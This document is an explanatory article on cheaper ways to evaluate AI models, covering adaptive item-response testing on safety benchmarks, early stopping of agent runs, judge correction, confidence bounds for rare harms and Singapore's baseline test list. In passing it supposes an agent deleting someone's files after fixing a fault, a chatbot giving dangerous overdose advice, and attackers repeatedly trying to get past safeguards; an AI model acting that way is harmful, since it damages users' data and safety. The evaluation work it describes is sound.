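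Carefully chosen items can do better than random ones. Under the item response formula, the information that an item provides about a model's ability, called its Fisher information, is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of passing the item and a is the item's discrimination. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many items of each kind an evaluator would need for a standard error of 0.5, which takes a total of 4.

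| Kind of item | Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty matches ability, discrimination 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4 |
| Difficulty matches ability, discrimination 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| Difficulty 2 below ability, discrimination 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 57 |

An evaluator learns very little from an item that the model almost always passes, because the result was nearly certain in advance. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, had too few tasks of suitable difficulty to give a precise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for its result ran from 5 to 66 hours.

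Adaptive testing chooses items to suit each model. The program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that level, and updates the estimate after the answer. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. This continues until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate models' scores and rankings on several safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten such items estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. These benchmarks have between 296 and 1,318 usable items, so using only ten reduces the number of items by 97–99%.

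The advantage over random items shrinks quickly as the test grows. It was 4–21% with 25 items, but with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run a few hundred items can pick them at random, which is simpler and needs no statistical model.

Adaptive tests also need a lot of complete results from earlier evaluations, which someone has to pay for before the tests can save money. To learn which items are informative, the researchers used complete answers from three quarters of their models, then tried the short tests on the rest. They also warn that the same items may not remain informative for future models.

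Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar savings on six safety benchmarks. Wherever a short adaptive test reached a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking, it needed at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024 the saving was 99.9%, which implies about six items instead of 5,694. Fixed short tests saved between 80% and 99.8%. They are easier to run, and because every model gets the same items, anyone can compare two models question by question.

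A correct ranking is enough to choose the safest of ten models, but checking whether a model meets a minimum score requires an accurate measurement. The fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness had a typical error of about 0.05, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital that requires a score of at least 0.95 can't rely on such a test to tell a model at 0.93 from one at 0.97.

Agents are much harder to test cheaply than models answering fixed questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the rankings. For agents, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. Each remaining task still requires a long, expensive run.

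Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead. In one example, an agent fixed a software fault at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps on testing. The researchers trained a program on records of earlier agents to predict whether a run will succeed, and they stop the run once the prediction is certain enough. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13–26% of steps. On SWE-bench Verified, it saved 26% of steps by stopping about 35% of runs early. Its predictions for those runs were 95% accurate, and each agent's score changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it suits safety tests poorly, because an agent that has already fixed the fault might still delete someone's files later in the run.

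### Dividing effort among models and judges

Evaluators usually give every model the same number of items. When the aim is to find the best model, this wastes money on models that are clearly behind. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat this as best-arm identification, the task of finding the best of several options when each trial costs money. They first test every model on a few items, then repeatedly pick a model to test next, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank.

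With 20 models, the leader gets about 28% of the remaining tests and the runner-up 14%, instead of 5% each. If the ranking stays the same throughout, this nearly halves the standard error of the difference between the top two. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal under assumptions such as equally noisy scores for every model. The rule still wastes tests when the leader is far ahead, so they also propose a version that chooses the test most likely to settle an uncertain comparison. Both versions suit a buyer, but a regulator that wants to know whether any model on the market is dangerous should not neglect those at the bottom of a quality ranking.

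An evaluator can also check whether more evidence could change the choice. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, study a company that assigns models to different kinds of work under a fixed budget. Suppose model P scores 80 and model Q scores 70 on support tickets, and either score could be wrong by 4 points. P would still win by 76 to 74 in the worst case, so more testing can't change the choice. If P scores 75 and Q scores 73 on summaries, Q could be ahead by 77 to 71, so the company should spend its money on testing summaries.

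When tasks share a budget, choosing an expensive model for one leaves less for the others. Khosravi and Huo therefore calculate the best overall assignment of models to tasks twice. They first use the estimated scores, then lower the score of every chosen model and raise all the others as far as the evidence allows. If the original assignment is still the best, the decision is settled. Otherwise, the differences between the two assignments show where to test next.

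With the uncertainty found in real data, this check settled only 1 of 210 cases. The main obstacle was that recorded scores did not reliably measure what the company wanted. If an automatic judge is biased toward one model's style, scoring more of that model's answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Better judgements can correct this, and an evaluator does not need them for every answer. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 replies and calls 12% of them harmful. Experts judge another 200 and call 15% harmful, while the language model calls 11% of those same 200 harmful. The corrected estimate is

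12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

If the experts and the language model disagree about 8% of the 200 replies, the standard error is about 2 points, compared with 2.5 points using the experts' ratings alone. The model's cheap judgements therefore help only modestly in this example. They help more when the model agrees with the experts more often. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several judges with different prices and calculates how many ratings to buy from each. The extended method relies mainly on the cheaper automatic judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as it grows.

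### Why short tests miss rare harms

Ten well-chosen items may rank models accurately, but they can't show that a serious failure is rare. Suppose a model has no failures in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

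The last column of the table uses Claude Fable 5.1's September cost of $3.76 per task. Many safety questions cost less, but long agent tests can cost more.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Cost at $3.76 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $38 |
| 100 | 3% | $376 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,128 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $11,280 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | $11.3 million |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a rate of 1,000 failures per million conversations, which may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for advice that could kill someone.

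The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions. Adaptive tests break the second assumption because they select the items expected to be most informative, so the 3/n limit does not apply to them directly. Attackers also do not behave like a random sample of users. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

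Evaluators can learn more from the same number of trials by testing where failures are likely. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses only when a user mentions medicines, which happens in 1% of conversations. If it passes 300 trials drawn from those conversations, its failure rate is probably below 1% in them and therefore below 0.01% across all conversations. Reaching the same conclusion with random conversations would take 30,000 trials. The calculation fails if the chatbot also gives such advice in conversations that the evaluator thought were harmless.

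For the rarest and most severe harms, evaluators need evidence other than a pass rate. They can test whether a model has the capability to cause the harm. They can pay skilled people to search for failures, since a single failure proves that a weakness exists, however rare it is in ordinary use. A developer can also release the model to a small group of users first and monitor what happens, which provides far more trials than any test budget could buy. This approach only makes sense for harms that the developer can notice and stop before they become catastrophic.

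Short tests are more useful for noticing that a model has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40 items were enough to distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of their eight benchmarks. A company that uses a model through its developer's service could run short tests monthly and pay for a longer evaluation only when the results shift.

### Singapore's baseline and three ways to spend $12,000

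A fixed list spares evaluators from estimating probabilities and losses. In October 2023, AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a draft from Singapore, recommended testing every language model for at least five attributes before deployment:

- bias
- factuality
- toxicity
- robustness
- data governance, which here means whether a model repeats its training data

The list came from principles that Singapore already used to test other kinds of AI. AI Verify Foundation kept the principles that it could measure by testing the model and that applied to every use. It dropped explainability because nobody could reliably explain a language model's answers, and reproducibility because a creative-writing tool need not give the same answer twice. It also dropped security and human oversight because they mostly concern the organisation that runs the system. That left robustness,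 fairness and data governance. In the draft, the foundation added factuality under robustness and toxicity under fairness.

The draft does not rank its five attributes, so it does not help an evaluator who can measure only two. The attributes also omit capabilities, which the draft leaves to the organisation deploying the model, and extreme risks such as cyberattacks, which it discusses elsewhere. For a powerful coding agent, a test of hacking ability would probably have a higher value of information than a test of toxicity. TruthfulQA, the draft's suggested factuality test, also adds less for a buyer who already has capability scores. Its correlation with capability in the *Safetywashing* study was 0.81, which leaves only about a third of the variance in models' ranks unexplained.

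A fixed minimum still has advantages. Developers can't drop a test because they expect a bad result, and buyers can compare models more easily. The draft also recommended tests suited to a model's actual users where such tests exist, and general tests otherwise.

People who hold the three views about dimensions would divide the same budget differently. Suppose a hospital has $12,000 to compare three models that summarise patients' notes, and a clinician's check of one summary costs $10, so the hospital can afford 400 checks per model.

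| View | How it would test each model | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate dimensions | 50 checks on each of eight dimensions | Each failure rate is probably below 6% |
| A few underlying factors | 25 chosen items for each of three safety factors | The model ranks well on general tests of those factors |
| Risks and uses | 300 checks for omitted allergies and 100 for privacy leaks | Omissions are probably below 1% and leaks below 3% |

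The second plan is by far the cheapest. It would cost $2,250 at the clinician's rate and less with automatic scoring. But general questions about refusal and truthfulness are a poor test of whether a model omits allergies. The first plan is the most likely to reveal a problem that nobody expected, but a 6% chance of omitting an allergy would be far too high. The third plan fits this hospital best because the hospital knows how it will use the model. A developer releasing a general-purpose model knows much less about its uses and should spend more of its budget on breadth.

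The hospital can also combine the plans. If it can rule out one model from published scores, it can run 600 checks on each of the other two. It could use 450 to look for omitted allergies and 100 to look for privacy leaks. Finding no omitted allergies in the 450 would lower the limit to about 0.7%. For the remaining 50, a clinician could read summaries of randomly chosen notes and look for anything wrong. If a model made some other mistake in 10% of its summaries, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 50 contained it.
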